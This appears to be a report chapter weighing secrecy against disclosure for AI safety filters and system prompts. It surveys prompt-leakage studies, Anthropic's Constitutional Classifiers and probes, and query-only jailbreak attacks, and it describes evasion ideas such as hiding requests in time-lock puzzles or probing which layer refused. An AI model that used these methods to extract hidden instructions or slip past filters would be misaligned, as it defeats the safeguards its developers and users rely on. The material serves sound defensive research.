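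The argument for disclosure assumes that outside review finds flaws, which depends partly on how companies treat the people looking for them. Companies used to respond to reports of security flaws with legal threats, and some still do, but many now pay for such reports. Hall and colleagues think AI companies are repeating those early mistakes. The terms of service of many AI products prohibit or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some developers have told researchers to remove parts of their findings.

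The best example for advocates of outside review comes from anonymised data. Some experts had doubted for years that removing names from a dataset would protect the people in it, but organisations kept publishing such data, including Netflix viewing histories. They took the danger seriously only after researchers identified people in the records. That work contributed to differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a dataset reveals about any one person. The case supports publishing attacks, because warnings without a demonstration had achieved little. It is also a reason for caution about publishing everything else, because nobody could take the Netflix data back.

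An AI developer might answer that it can get outside review without publishing, by giving selected testers more access than customers have. This is a fair reply about expertise but a weaker one about incentives, because the developer chooses the testers, and someone who disagrees with its choice can't look for themselves. Publishing doesn't guarantee review either, a caveat that Hall and colleagues take from Schneier.

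The assumption that designs leak is also only partly true of AI. Unlike a lock maker, the developer of a closed model can keep the filter on its own computers. But outsiders can learn about the filter from its decisions, and a thief needs to copy the weights only once. It would be rash to assume either that the weights will leak or that they will stay secret.

Software offers some evidence that many attackers would not find flaws as soon, or at all, without disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. If attackers had already known about these flaws, the form of disclosure should have made little difference. The evidence concerns individual flaws rather than whole designs,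 and it supports telling the developer first more than it supports permanent secrecy.

Whether the argument carries over to AI depends on what the developer is hiding. Several groups rebuilt GPT-2 within months, so a developer probably can't keep a general method to itself for long. A particular filter's mistakes are harder to rediscover because they depend on that filter's weights. Hiding those weights gives less protection if attacks built on other filters often work on this one too.

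Hall and colleagues also concede that the analogy with security has limits. Developers can usually separate the design of ordinary software from the private data it handles. A trained model gets its behaviour from its training data, so reviewers learn little from the untrained design, but releasing the weights may expose some of the data. That exposure could be a serious problem for a filter trained on examples of dangerous answers. The dependence on training data also makes it less clear whom to tell about a flaw, since the developer, the owner of the data and the people described in it may all have an interest.

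Hall and colleagues' other concession concerns metrics, the measurements developers use to train or judge a system. They quote Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If people know exactly how a system will score them, they can work on the score instead of on what it was supposed to measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where publishing how a system works doesn't in itself make the system less useful. This is a large concession, because Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that would work just as well after the enemy had read the manual, and a system built around a metric may work less well once people know the metric.

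On misuse, Hall and colleagues point to encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor. Security researchers defended both, even though criminals use them, because dissidents and journalists depend on the same functions. But Hall and colleagues call the parallel limited and say that the right decision depends on context. They also don't ask anyone to disclose every detail. Their disagreement with Shevlane and Dafoe is therefore smaller than it looks, and is mostly about who has the burden of proof. Hall and colleagues would start from openness and ask a developer to justify its secrets, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe would want evidence that publication helps defence before assuming that it does.

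### Why a filter is harder to patch than a program

The assumption that designers can fix flaws is the weakest of the four when applied to AI. Suppose a program crashes because it doesn't check the length of a user's name. A programmer adds the check and tests it, and that bug is gone from every updated copy. The program may have other bugs, but the programmer knows what caused this one and can usually tell that the fix worked.

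A learned filter infers the boundary between harmful and harmless text from a large number of examples, and it misclassifies some inputs that nobody has listed. The developer can't fix these errors by correcting a faulty line of code. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can add it and variations on it to the training data and retrain the filter. The new filter will probably block the reported input and many similar ones, but nobody knows in advance which similar inputs it will still miss. Retraining may also change other decisions, so that the filter starts blocking a student's chemistry homework. The developer could instead make the filter stricter across the board, but it would then block more legitimate users.

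The Grover team ran into a version of this problem with its detector for articles that Grover wrote. When the team used the detector to remove the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The detector recovered when the team trained it on many of these harder articles, which Shevlane and Dafoe compare to a vaccine. The comparison is good because a vaccine works against the strains its makers had in mind and may do little against new ones.

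Anderson gives an extreme example that fits a filter rather well. A system has a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. An attacker can use any of them, and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find and fix about a thousand bugs, but the chance that these include the one the attacker finds is only one in a thousand. If a filter's mistakes are like this, each report of a mistake is true and useful, but fixing it leaves the filter almost as easy to get past as before.

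Ordinary software may not be so different from filters, though, since completely fixing one bug does not make a program secure. Anderson cites work by Eric Rescorla, who examined databases of software flaws and concluded that finding and fixing them depletes the supply very slowly. Rescorla also concluded that disclosing and fixing flaws could do more harm than good, because patched software hardly gets safer while unpatched copies become trivial to attack.

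But Rescorla worries mainly about unpatched copies, and a closed model's filter has none once the developer replaces it. Repairs are thus harder for AI developers to make than for software companies, but often easier to distribute. Which difference matters more depends on whether a filter's errors have common causes. If a thousand jailbreaks all exploit one gap in the training data, a single report could let the developer block most of them. If the jailbreaks are unrelated, the developer will have to fix them one at a time for as long as the filter is in use. One test is whether retraining on reported jailbreaks makes the next, unrelated jailbreak harder to find. If it consistently does, the case for disclosure in AI is much closer to the case in software.

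Some people think the AI field should follow biosecurity instead, where researchers are more reluctant to publish. Hall and colleagues mention that Sam Marks raised this comparison because vulnerabilities are hard to fix in both fields. The comparison fits dangerous capabilities better than it fits filters. While the developer of a closed model repairs a filter, it can close accounts and use other layers to block what the filter misses, which nobody can do with a virus that is already spreading.

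### Publishing a filter's weights and publishing its rules

The framework gives different answers for two parts of the same filter. The first part is the weights, in the case where a developer uses the filter to guard its own closed model. Attackers could not easily get these weights unless they were published, and would need little skill to use them. In Swire's terms, publishing them turns a defence on someone else's system into packaged software. If the filter misses 5% of an attacker's attempts at random, the attacker needs 20 tries on average to get one through. On the developer's service, those tries would include about 19 blocked requests from one account, which would give the developer good reason to investigate it, but the developer would not see tries made on a private copy.

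Researchers and small companies would also gain something from disclosure. But each repair would be partial, and companies that had downloaded the old version would have to replace it themselves. Disclosing the filter that a developer relies on seems to help attackers more.

OpenAI faced a small version of this choice in 2019, when it published a detector along with the largest GPT-2. The detector caught about 95% of the model's text. OpenAI acknowledged that the release would let adversaries "better evade detection", but went ahead to help research. This was easier to justify because OpenAI didn't think the detector was accurate enough for anyone to rely on by itself. A few months earlier, it had estimated that a working system might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

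A developer can get many of the benefits of disclosure with less of the risk by publishing a related filter and keeping the one it uses private, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. How much this reduces the risk depends on the two filters making different mistakes, because an attacker may be able to practise on the public one if they are very similar.

The written rules are a better candidate for publication. Attackers can already guess most of them, such as a ban on requests for ransomware, and can infer others from what the filter blocks. The rules also don't show where the filter departs from them, which is what an attacker wants to know. Defenders gain more from publication, because a hospital's security team can see whether its work should be allowed and complain if the filter blocks it, and outside experts can spot gaps in the rules.

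Goodhart's law still applies, because people will phrase requests to fall just inside a published rule. If the rule is well drawn, someone who actually complies with it gets only help that the developer was willing to give. If the rule permits something dangerous, the developer can rewrite it. A rule resembles a program more than a filter does, because a reader can point to the faulty sentence and the developer can replace it. A filter trained on the rules then has to be retrained, with uncertain results, but everyone can at least agree on what it should do.

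Some rules should still stay private. A rule that listed the hardest steps in making a pathogen, so that the filter could watch for them, would help someone trying to make it. The exact score at which a filter blocks a request is also better kept private. An attacker who can obtain the scores could use it to work out how close an attempt came, and it is of little use to a customer who wants to know what is allowed.

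Publishing the rules is riskier for a filter like gpt-oss-safeguard, because its weights are already public and the rules are the only part an attacker is missing. Like a good cryptographic key, the rules are easy to change, since the developer can rewrite them in minutes without retraining anything. But they are not random, as a good key should be. A policy against helping with cyberattacks has to cover roughly what any sensible person would expect, so an attacker can write a plausible version and test against that.

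## System prompts: how often they leak

A system prompt, like a filter's written policy, is plain text that its developer can rewrite in minutes. It is harder to keep secret because the model reads it in every conversation and can repeat anything it has read. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) defines a leak as any unauthorised reconstruction of the hidden instructions from a model's answers, either word for word or in meaning. Studies differ in how much of a prompt must be recovered to count as a leak, so their reported rates are not directly comparable.

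### Why a model can reveal its instructions

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any documents or search results as one stream of text. Labels mark which part came from the developer and which from the user, but the model processes all the text the same way. Nothing in its design stops it from copying the system prompt into an answer. Often it should repeat some of the prompt, for example when the prompt contains a shop's opening hours and a customer asks for them.

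Developers train a model to hold back the rest by showing it examples in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt and rewarding it for following the prompt. The model learns to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, but this tendency can fail on requests unlike those in training. An operating system, by contrast, checks a user's permissions before it opens a protected file, and the wording of the request doesn't affect the result.

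In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this ranking fails by measuring attention in three small open-weight models. Attention weights determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. When a leak succeeded, the model was already giving little attention to the instruction not to reveal the prompt, and much more to the user's request, as it produced the first word of its answer.

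Yang and colleagues found that the imbalance begins with only slight differences in the raw scores a model gives each piece of text. The model converts these scores to weights with an exponential function, which magnifies the differences, so a piece that scores 3 gets about seven times the weight of one that scores 1. The researchers' evidence that the imbalance causes leaks is mostly correlational. They built a defence that shifts attention back towards the instruction, and it reduced leaks, but they also trained it directly to refuse, so its success doesn't prove that attention was the cause.

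### Three measurements

Yang and colleagues also tested 200 real applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each application requests from public collections, repeating each request ten times. Where they could reach an application's developer, they asked whether the text it returned was the actual prompt. Otherwise they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten attempts returned the same content and two researchers agreed that it was a leak.

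Overall, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their system prompts, with rates between 81% and 93.5% on each platform. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction not to reveal them. Such instructions often fail, but we can't tell how much they help because the paper doesn't report how many of the applications that didn't leak also had one.

Those products often come from individuals or small companies. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, instead tested the underlying models, using the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and told the model to protect it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code through ordinary messages. It succeeded with 296 of 363 models. Of the rest,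 50 answered without revealing the code and 17 couldn't be tested, for instance because they only handled audio. About nine in ten of the successes came from a single message. The model that powered the attacking agent was among those that leaked.

The result is easy to check because nobody could guess the planted code's 16 random characters. But a capture shows only that the model followed a user's request over its instructions at least once. It doesn't show how often the model would do so, or that it would reveal something it could recognise as sensitive, such as a patient's records. A capture also isn't a jailbreak in the sense of getting harmful help, because the code is harmless.

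Failure to capture a model's code is also weak evidence of safety, because another attacker might succeed and the test ignored partial leaks. Still, the agent and its operator tried hard. In the last stage, they held roughly 2,700 conversations and captured one more code. Many of the newest models did not leak their codes, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 all did. Newer models seem to be better at keeping the code secret, though progress has been uneven. GPT-5 also kept its code secret, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not.

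The third study, *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had an AI agent try to recover the system prompts of 41 commercial models, and counted all 41 as successes. Closed models took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation and open-weight models 2.4. These successes were of a different kind from those in the planted-code test. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were word for word, 29% described specific rules in detail, and the remaining 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

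### How to verify a recovered prompt

A plausible prompt extracted from a model may not be real, because models also make up plausible text. Zheng and colleagues checked whether repeated attempts agreed. They asked for the prompt several times, in the same way and in different ways, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. They counted an average score of 0.7 or more as success, where 1 means practically identical.

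Comparing a model's answers with each other can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. A company is unlikely to write a competitor's name into its own system prompt, so these models must have learned at least that part in training. Some models may not have had a hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter rather than the developers' consumer apps, and Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to its app prompts do not apply to its API, the interface through which other software uses Claude. In the generic answers, the models may partly be describing how they were trained to behave.

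A better check is to compare the recovered text with the original. Zheng and colleagues compared the text recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast with the prompt xAI had published, and found a similarity of 0.89. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they used text that others had obtained by decompiling the software, and found 0.94. The similarity was 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, two open-source programming tools whose prompts anyone can read. Two texts on the same subject can score fairly high without sharing any particular rule, so these scores aren't percentages of the prompt recovered.

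So the 100% rate is best set aside. The finding that roughly nine in ten real applications leak is better supported. It agrees with an earlier study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT vulnerable, according to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues.

### What leaked prompts contain

Every leaked prompt in the study by Yang and colleagues described the application's task and operating rules, often well enough for someone to build a copy. Much smaller shares contained something more sensitive:

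- details of the application's internal workflow, such as which tools it calls (5.1%)
- private documents from its knowledge base (4.7%)
- the developer's personal details, in some cases a home address (2.9%)
- access credentials and similar secrets (1.6%)
- internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and other attacks (0.8%).

The last two figures correspond to about 17 and 9 applications. One of the 17 was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt. Anyone who extracted the prompt could use the mapping service at the developer's expense.

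All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid or credited the researchers under their reward schemes. The other four did not formally rate the leaks.

### Defences against leaks

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its system prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this by giving four leading models of the time a known prompt and comparing it with what their agent recovered. The instruction lowered the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.68, though the score rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A long instruction describing the known kinds of attack lowered the average to 0.59.

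Stronger defences exist, but most make the application worse at its job. Yang and colleagues tested several on three small models, using 50 realistic system prompts, 200 attacks per model and about 5,000 ordinary requests. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10, both for how much of the prompt they revealed and for how useful they were. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta:

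| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to reveal the prompt | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Four other changes to the prompt's wording | 5.6 to 7.1 | 7.1 to 7.6 |
| Checking answers for signs of a leak | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Replacing the prompt's text with learned numbers (two methods) | 1.1 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Keeping the text and adding learned numbers after it | 1.4 | 7.1 |

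The learned numbers take the place of words in the model's input but don't correspond to any text. Replacing the whole prompt with them leaves little to quote, but they reproduce a complicated set of rules badly. The researchers' own defence, AREA (last row), keeps the prompt intact and uses the numbers to strengthen the instruction to protect it. It clearly did best overall, though on a test its inventors designed. It weakened under a deliberately unrealistic attack, in which the attacker could check each attempt against the real prompt, although most of what leaked was paraphrase. Only whoever runs the model can insert such numbers, so a developer who rents a model has to wait for the platform to offer this option.

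A model may reveal a secret without ever stating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then trained a separate program to infer the number from the models' answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the program recovered two-digit numbers every time. With Claude, it also recovered 82% of four-digit numbers exactly, compared with a one in 10,000 chance for a random guess.

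Longer secrets leaked less, and two of the eight models leaked nothing useful beyond two digits. The attacker also has to know how long the number is. But more capable models generally leaked more, and Claude leaked much more with a long, detailed confidentiality policy than with a one-line instruction. So the newest models' resistance to direct requests doesn't make it safe to put a PIN in a prompt.

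### The case for withholding prompts

Developers still have two decent reasons to withhold their prompts. The first is commercial. Many applications on the GPT Store and Poe consist of little more than a prompt and someone else's model, so anyone who has the prompt can nearly reproduce the product. This matters less to a company like Anthropic, whose customers are mainly paying for the model.

The second is that people can evade rules more easily once they have read them. Zheng and colleagues describe extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks, because a prompt may list the tools a model can use and the exceptions under which it will help. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, an AI programming assistant, in which an attacker could use details from the prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files.

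OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, thinks a developer who worries about prompt leaks has put the protection in the wrong place. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises that a prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. Its example is a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. A customer might persuade the chatbot to ignore a limit that exists only in the prompt, without ever reading the exact wording. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, a customer who extracts the prompt learns a number that the bank could safely publish. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application and watching what it refuses.

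In August 2026 OWASP widened this entry and renamed it "Hidden Context Exposure". According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it now covers everything the model reads that users can't see, including descriptions of its tools and retrieved policy documents. OWASP now treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and tells developers to assume that attackers can discover all this hidden text.

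The Windsurf case fits this view, since the attack also needed a tool without proper protection. The argument about evasion has another weakness. To extract a protected prompt, an attacker must usually get the model to put a user's request above the developer's instructions. Someone who can do that may be able to override the prompt's other rules in the same way, even without having read them, although a model may reveal its prompt easily and still refuse to help with a weapon. Hiding a rule therefore mainly protects it from the least dangerous attackers, those who couldn't have extracted it.

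A developer can follow all of OWASP's advice and still keep a prompt confidential, for commercial reasons or to make attackers work a little harder.

### Developers that publish their prompts

Some developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic does so for its consumer apps, and Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praises the company for including past versions, which let readers see what has changed. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for two of its other products, Claude Code and Cowork, or the descriptions of Claude's tools. For current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Users can still obtain unpublished material by asking Claude for it. Willison got the tool descriptions in April 2026 by asking for a list, and Zheng and colleagues got Claude Code's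 prompt, which runs to 6,973 tokens (words or parts of words), by asking Claude Code.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, started publishing after an embarrassment. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement reproduced by 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the May change got round xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to watch for problems around the clock. It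 also said it would post its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders notice a bad instruction that the company's own reviewers missed or never saw. But this works only if the posted prompt is the one in use, and an employee who can bypass a review might also fail to update GitHub. Outsiders can partly check the posted prompt by extracting the real one from the model. Zheng and colleagues found a close match between the two for Grok 4.1 Fast, which is some evidence that the posted prompt was genuine. They could make that comparison only because Grok's prompt was not perfectly secret.

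There is little evidence on whether publishing system prompts has made misuse easier. ITPro reported that when Anthropic began publishing its prompts, some people in the industry warned that attackers would benefit, but it concluded that the threat had not significantly increased. The leak studies don't settle the matter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how closely the leaked text matched the original, not how useful it was to an attacker. A proper test would give two groups of attackers the same model, show only one group the prompt, and compare how often each got harmful help. Until someone runs that test, the best argument that publication does little harm is that determined attackers could usually get the text anyway. One GitHub collection of prompts from Cursor, Replit and more than 30 other AI products has over 137,000 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks.

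### A system prompt judged as a secret

Of the four questions about any secret, how likely it is to leak has the clearest answer for system prompts. Every user can try to extract a prompt, and with most applications someone using publicly available requests will succeed. Prompts on the newest models are safer from direct requests but may still leak in other ways.

The attacker's gain varies far more. The attacker usually gets a description of how the product works, which mostly interests competitors. In about one leaking application in 60, the leak includes something like a working credential, which could be worth a lot to a thief.

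Replacing a leaked system prompt is quick but doesn't achieve much, because the new prompt goes to the same model and can leak in the same way. The developer may not even know that the old prompt has leaked, since the extraction looks much like any other conversation. Replacing some of the contents is more useful. The owner of the travel planner can cancel the mapping key and get a new one, although the developers whose home addresses leaked can't do the same with their addresses.

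How much protection remains after a system prompt leaks depends on who built the application. If an attacker reads the whole prompt of a closed model like GPT-6 Astra, the refusal training, filters and account checks are still in place. If a small application's rules exist only in its prompt, all it has left are any safeguards that came with the model. Its developer can protect it better by moving the rules and keys into ordinary software than by adding another instruction not to reveal the prompt.

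## Filters: what secrecy adds when attackers can still send queries

A chatbot can output its system prompt, but users can't get a filter to output its weights, because it runs on the developer's computers and returns only a decision to allow or block. Even with the weights hidden, anyone with an account can gradually learn how the filter behaves by sending requests and noting which get through.

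Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best example for judging how much it helps to keep filters secret. They guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published the method in unusual detail but kept the trained filters secret.

### What Anthropic published

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds such a filter. Staff start with a constitution like the one behind Fable 5's biology filter. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse then writes many examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers. Anthropic adds translated, reworded and disguised versions of these examples and trains the filter to tell permitted content from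 forbidden content. The paper prints its constitutions in an appendix but omits some details of the method for security reasons.

The first version had one filter for requests and another for answers. In an automated test on chemical weapons questions, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the filters on. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

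Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered all ten of its forbidden questions. About 183 of them took an active part, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. (A universal jailbreak did turn up in one of the company's bounty programmes, as Anthropic later acknowledged.)

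Anthropic had described the system's architecture to these testers, so their failure is some evidence that publishing a method does little damage. It is weaker evidence about a filter that people would want to use, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, and a filter that refuses so much is harder to get past.

### The two-stage filter of 2026

Testers got past the first version partly because each filter checked only one side of the conversation, and an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new filter that checks both together. With this change, testers found 2 serious flaws in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. One design change seems to have dealt with a whole family of jailbreaks, which is what software companies hope for when they pay people to report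 flaws.

The new filter also cost half as much again to run, so Anthropic split the work into two stages. The first is a probe, which reads Claude's activations while Claude is writing. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are the learned weights and *b* is a constant. The probe averages its recent scores so that one odd word doesn't set it off. It adds very little computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate filter would need about 8 billion.

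About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough on the probe to go to a second filter, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this purpose. The final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the second filter's. If Anthropic blocked every exchange with a final score above 1, an exchange that scored 4 on the probe and −3 on the second filter would get 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 3 = 0.85 and go through, despite its high probe score.

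The system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. It adds about 1% to computing costs. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk flaw, meaning a jailbreak that got detailed answers to at least six of eight target questions, but they found no universal jailbreak.

These are good results, but one flaw is too few for a precise comparison. At the first version's rate, testers would have found 3.7 flaws on average in that many attempts. If flaws turn up at random, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Paid testers also aren't the strongest attackers. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

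### Whether a filter's weights work like a key

Anthropic seems to be following Kerckhoffs's principle here, with a public method and secret weights. The weights resemble a key in some ways. Anthropic can change them without redesigning the system, and someone who knows the method but not the weights can't compute the filter's decisions on their own computer.

A good key is random, however, so knowing the old one doesn't help an attacker guess the new one. A retrained filter learns much the same boundary from much the same examples, so it will probably repeat many of its predecessor's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how several filters scored the same jailbreak attempts. Two text-reading filters of different sizes, trained on the same data, agreed more closely with each other than the probe did with the larger one. The study didn't compare successive versions of a single filter,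 but those would presumably agree at least as closely.

A developer could measure how closely retraining a filter resembles changing a cryptographic key. Suppose a new filter misses 2% of jailbreak attempts in general. The developer takes 1,000 inputs that beat the old filter, keeps them out of the training data, and tries them on the new one. If about 20 get through, knowing the old filter's weaknesses doesn't help attackers beat the new one, just as knowing an old key doesn't help with a new key. If 400 get through, 40% of the attackers' old inputs still work. Evidence from Cunningham and colleagues suggests that retraining the same kind of filter may not be enough to get the first result, so a developer who wants it should also change what the filter reads.

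A good key also doesn't leak when people use the system. An eavesdropper can collect millions of messages encrypted with AES and be no closer to finding the key. A filter reveals more through use. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers imitated the filtering decisions of three commercial systems for under $85, using only queries. They copied the filters' behaviour rather than their weights, and did not test Anthropic's filters.

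A thief who stole only the probe couldn't run it, because it reads Claude's activations, which can't be computed without Claude's weights. If the thief had those weights too, they could run Claude without any filter and would have no reason to study the probe. The second-stage filter's weights would be more useful to steal, because that filter reads ordinary text and can run without Claude's activations.

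### What monitoring and bans add

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated attack that succeeded against filters from Anthropic and OpenAI using only their "blocked" or "not blocked" results. The attack ran on accounts exempt from bans, an exemption real attackers don't get, and this makes a large difference.

Suppose an attack takes 600,000 queries and the filter flags half of them. If the developer bans an account after 50 flags, each account lasts about 100 queries, so the attacker needs 6,000 accounts. Getting them would take money and time, and the developer would easily notice thousands of new accounts all getting banned for the same reason.

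The rule would rarely hurt ordinary users. At the 0.05% rate from Anthropic's trial, somebody sending only harmless requests would collect 50 flags after about 100,000 requests. A virologist might reach 50 flags much sooner, so the developer would need people to review the bans.

The filter in this example has the same gaps as before, and an attacker with unlimited tries would find one. The protection comes from monitoring, because each failed attempt can get the attacker banned. Secrecy helps by keeping those attempts on the developer's own service, where it can monitor them, so a developer that hides its filter but never bans anyone loses most of the benefit.

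The UK AI Security Institute reports that both companies have added defences against its attack. It also advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many queries, as well as judging each query alone. But Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that judging similar queries as a group stopped most standard automated attacks but not adapted ones, even when the defence's settings were hidden. They did not test the use of account data or bans.

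Developers can also make each query less informative. If a three-digit combination lock clicked whenever one wheel reached the right number, a thief would need at most 30 tries to open it instead of 1,000. A layered safeguard has the same weakness if it reveals which layer blocked a request, because the attacker can then work on the layers one at a time. Developers should give the same kind of refusal, after the same delay, whether the request failed at the input filter, the model or the output filter. They should also keep the filters they use strictly separate from any models they release.

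Hiding which layer blocked a request takes the developer almost no effort, but it can annoy users. When an answer stops halfway through, it is fairly obvious that an output filter cut it off, and the only sure way to hide this is to make everyone wait for the complete answer. Honest users also want to know why a request failed. A reasonable compromise is to name the subject that triggered the block, such as biology, but not the layer.

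### The proof that weaker filters have gaps

None of this would be necessary if a developer could build a filter without gaps, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no one can build such a filter.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The solver has to do the squarings one after another to reach the answer, 16. The setter knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2^1024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, the setter can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and compute 2^4 = 16. If 77 is replaced with a number too long for anyone else to factor, only the setter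 can take the shortcut. The setter can then make everyone else's work as long as they like by asking for more squarings.

Ball and colleagues imagine an innocent-looking prompt with a harmful request locked inside such a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and act on the request. The filter has to decide sooner, and without the solution it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it could only block the prompt by blocking harmless ones too.

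The result depends on these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see inside it.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in.
- Time-lock puzzles really are slow to solve, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The model is one that the researchers designed for the proof, which looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds.

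The last assumption is the one least clearly true of real systems. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't extend the theorem to every model. The proof shows that some models can't be protected this way and leaves open whether Claude or GPT-6 Astra is among them, so the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result.

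Anthropic's probe also falls outside the first assumption, because it reads the model's activations. If Claude worked something out that a faster filter couldn't, the probe might detect signs of it with almost no extra computation. A filter on the answers can work even when a request is well hidden, because a plain recipe for a weapon is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, but it applies where the harm is too hard to judge. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

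In the proof, the researchers construct the hidden request using only one fact about the filter, a limit on its speed, so the same request gets past every filter below that limit. Reading the filter's weights would not help an attacker, so a developer would gain nothing by hiding them.

Real attackers, however, have to find the gaps, and a proof that gaps exist doesn't establish how long that will take. The same is true of a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, who adapted Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof to show that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev recommends constant testing and updates, so that the search takes more resources than attackers have, and limiting the damage when somebody succeeds anyway. Hiding a filter can make the gaps harder to find, but it can't close them.

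### OpenAI's public filters

OpenAI, by contrast, published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes. These public filters perform somewhat worse than Safety Reasoner, the internal tool whose approach they copy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a filter had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if every decision was right. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger public filter 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. On two simpler tests, the three scored within about two percentage points of each other.

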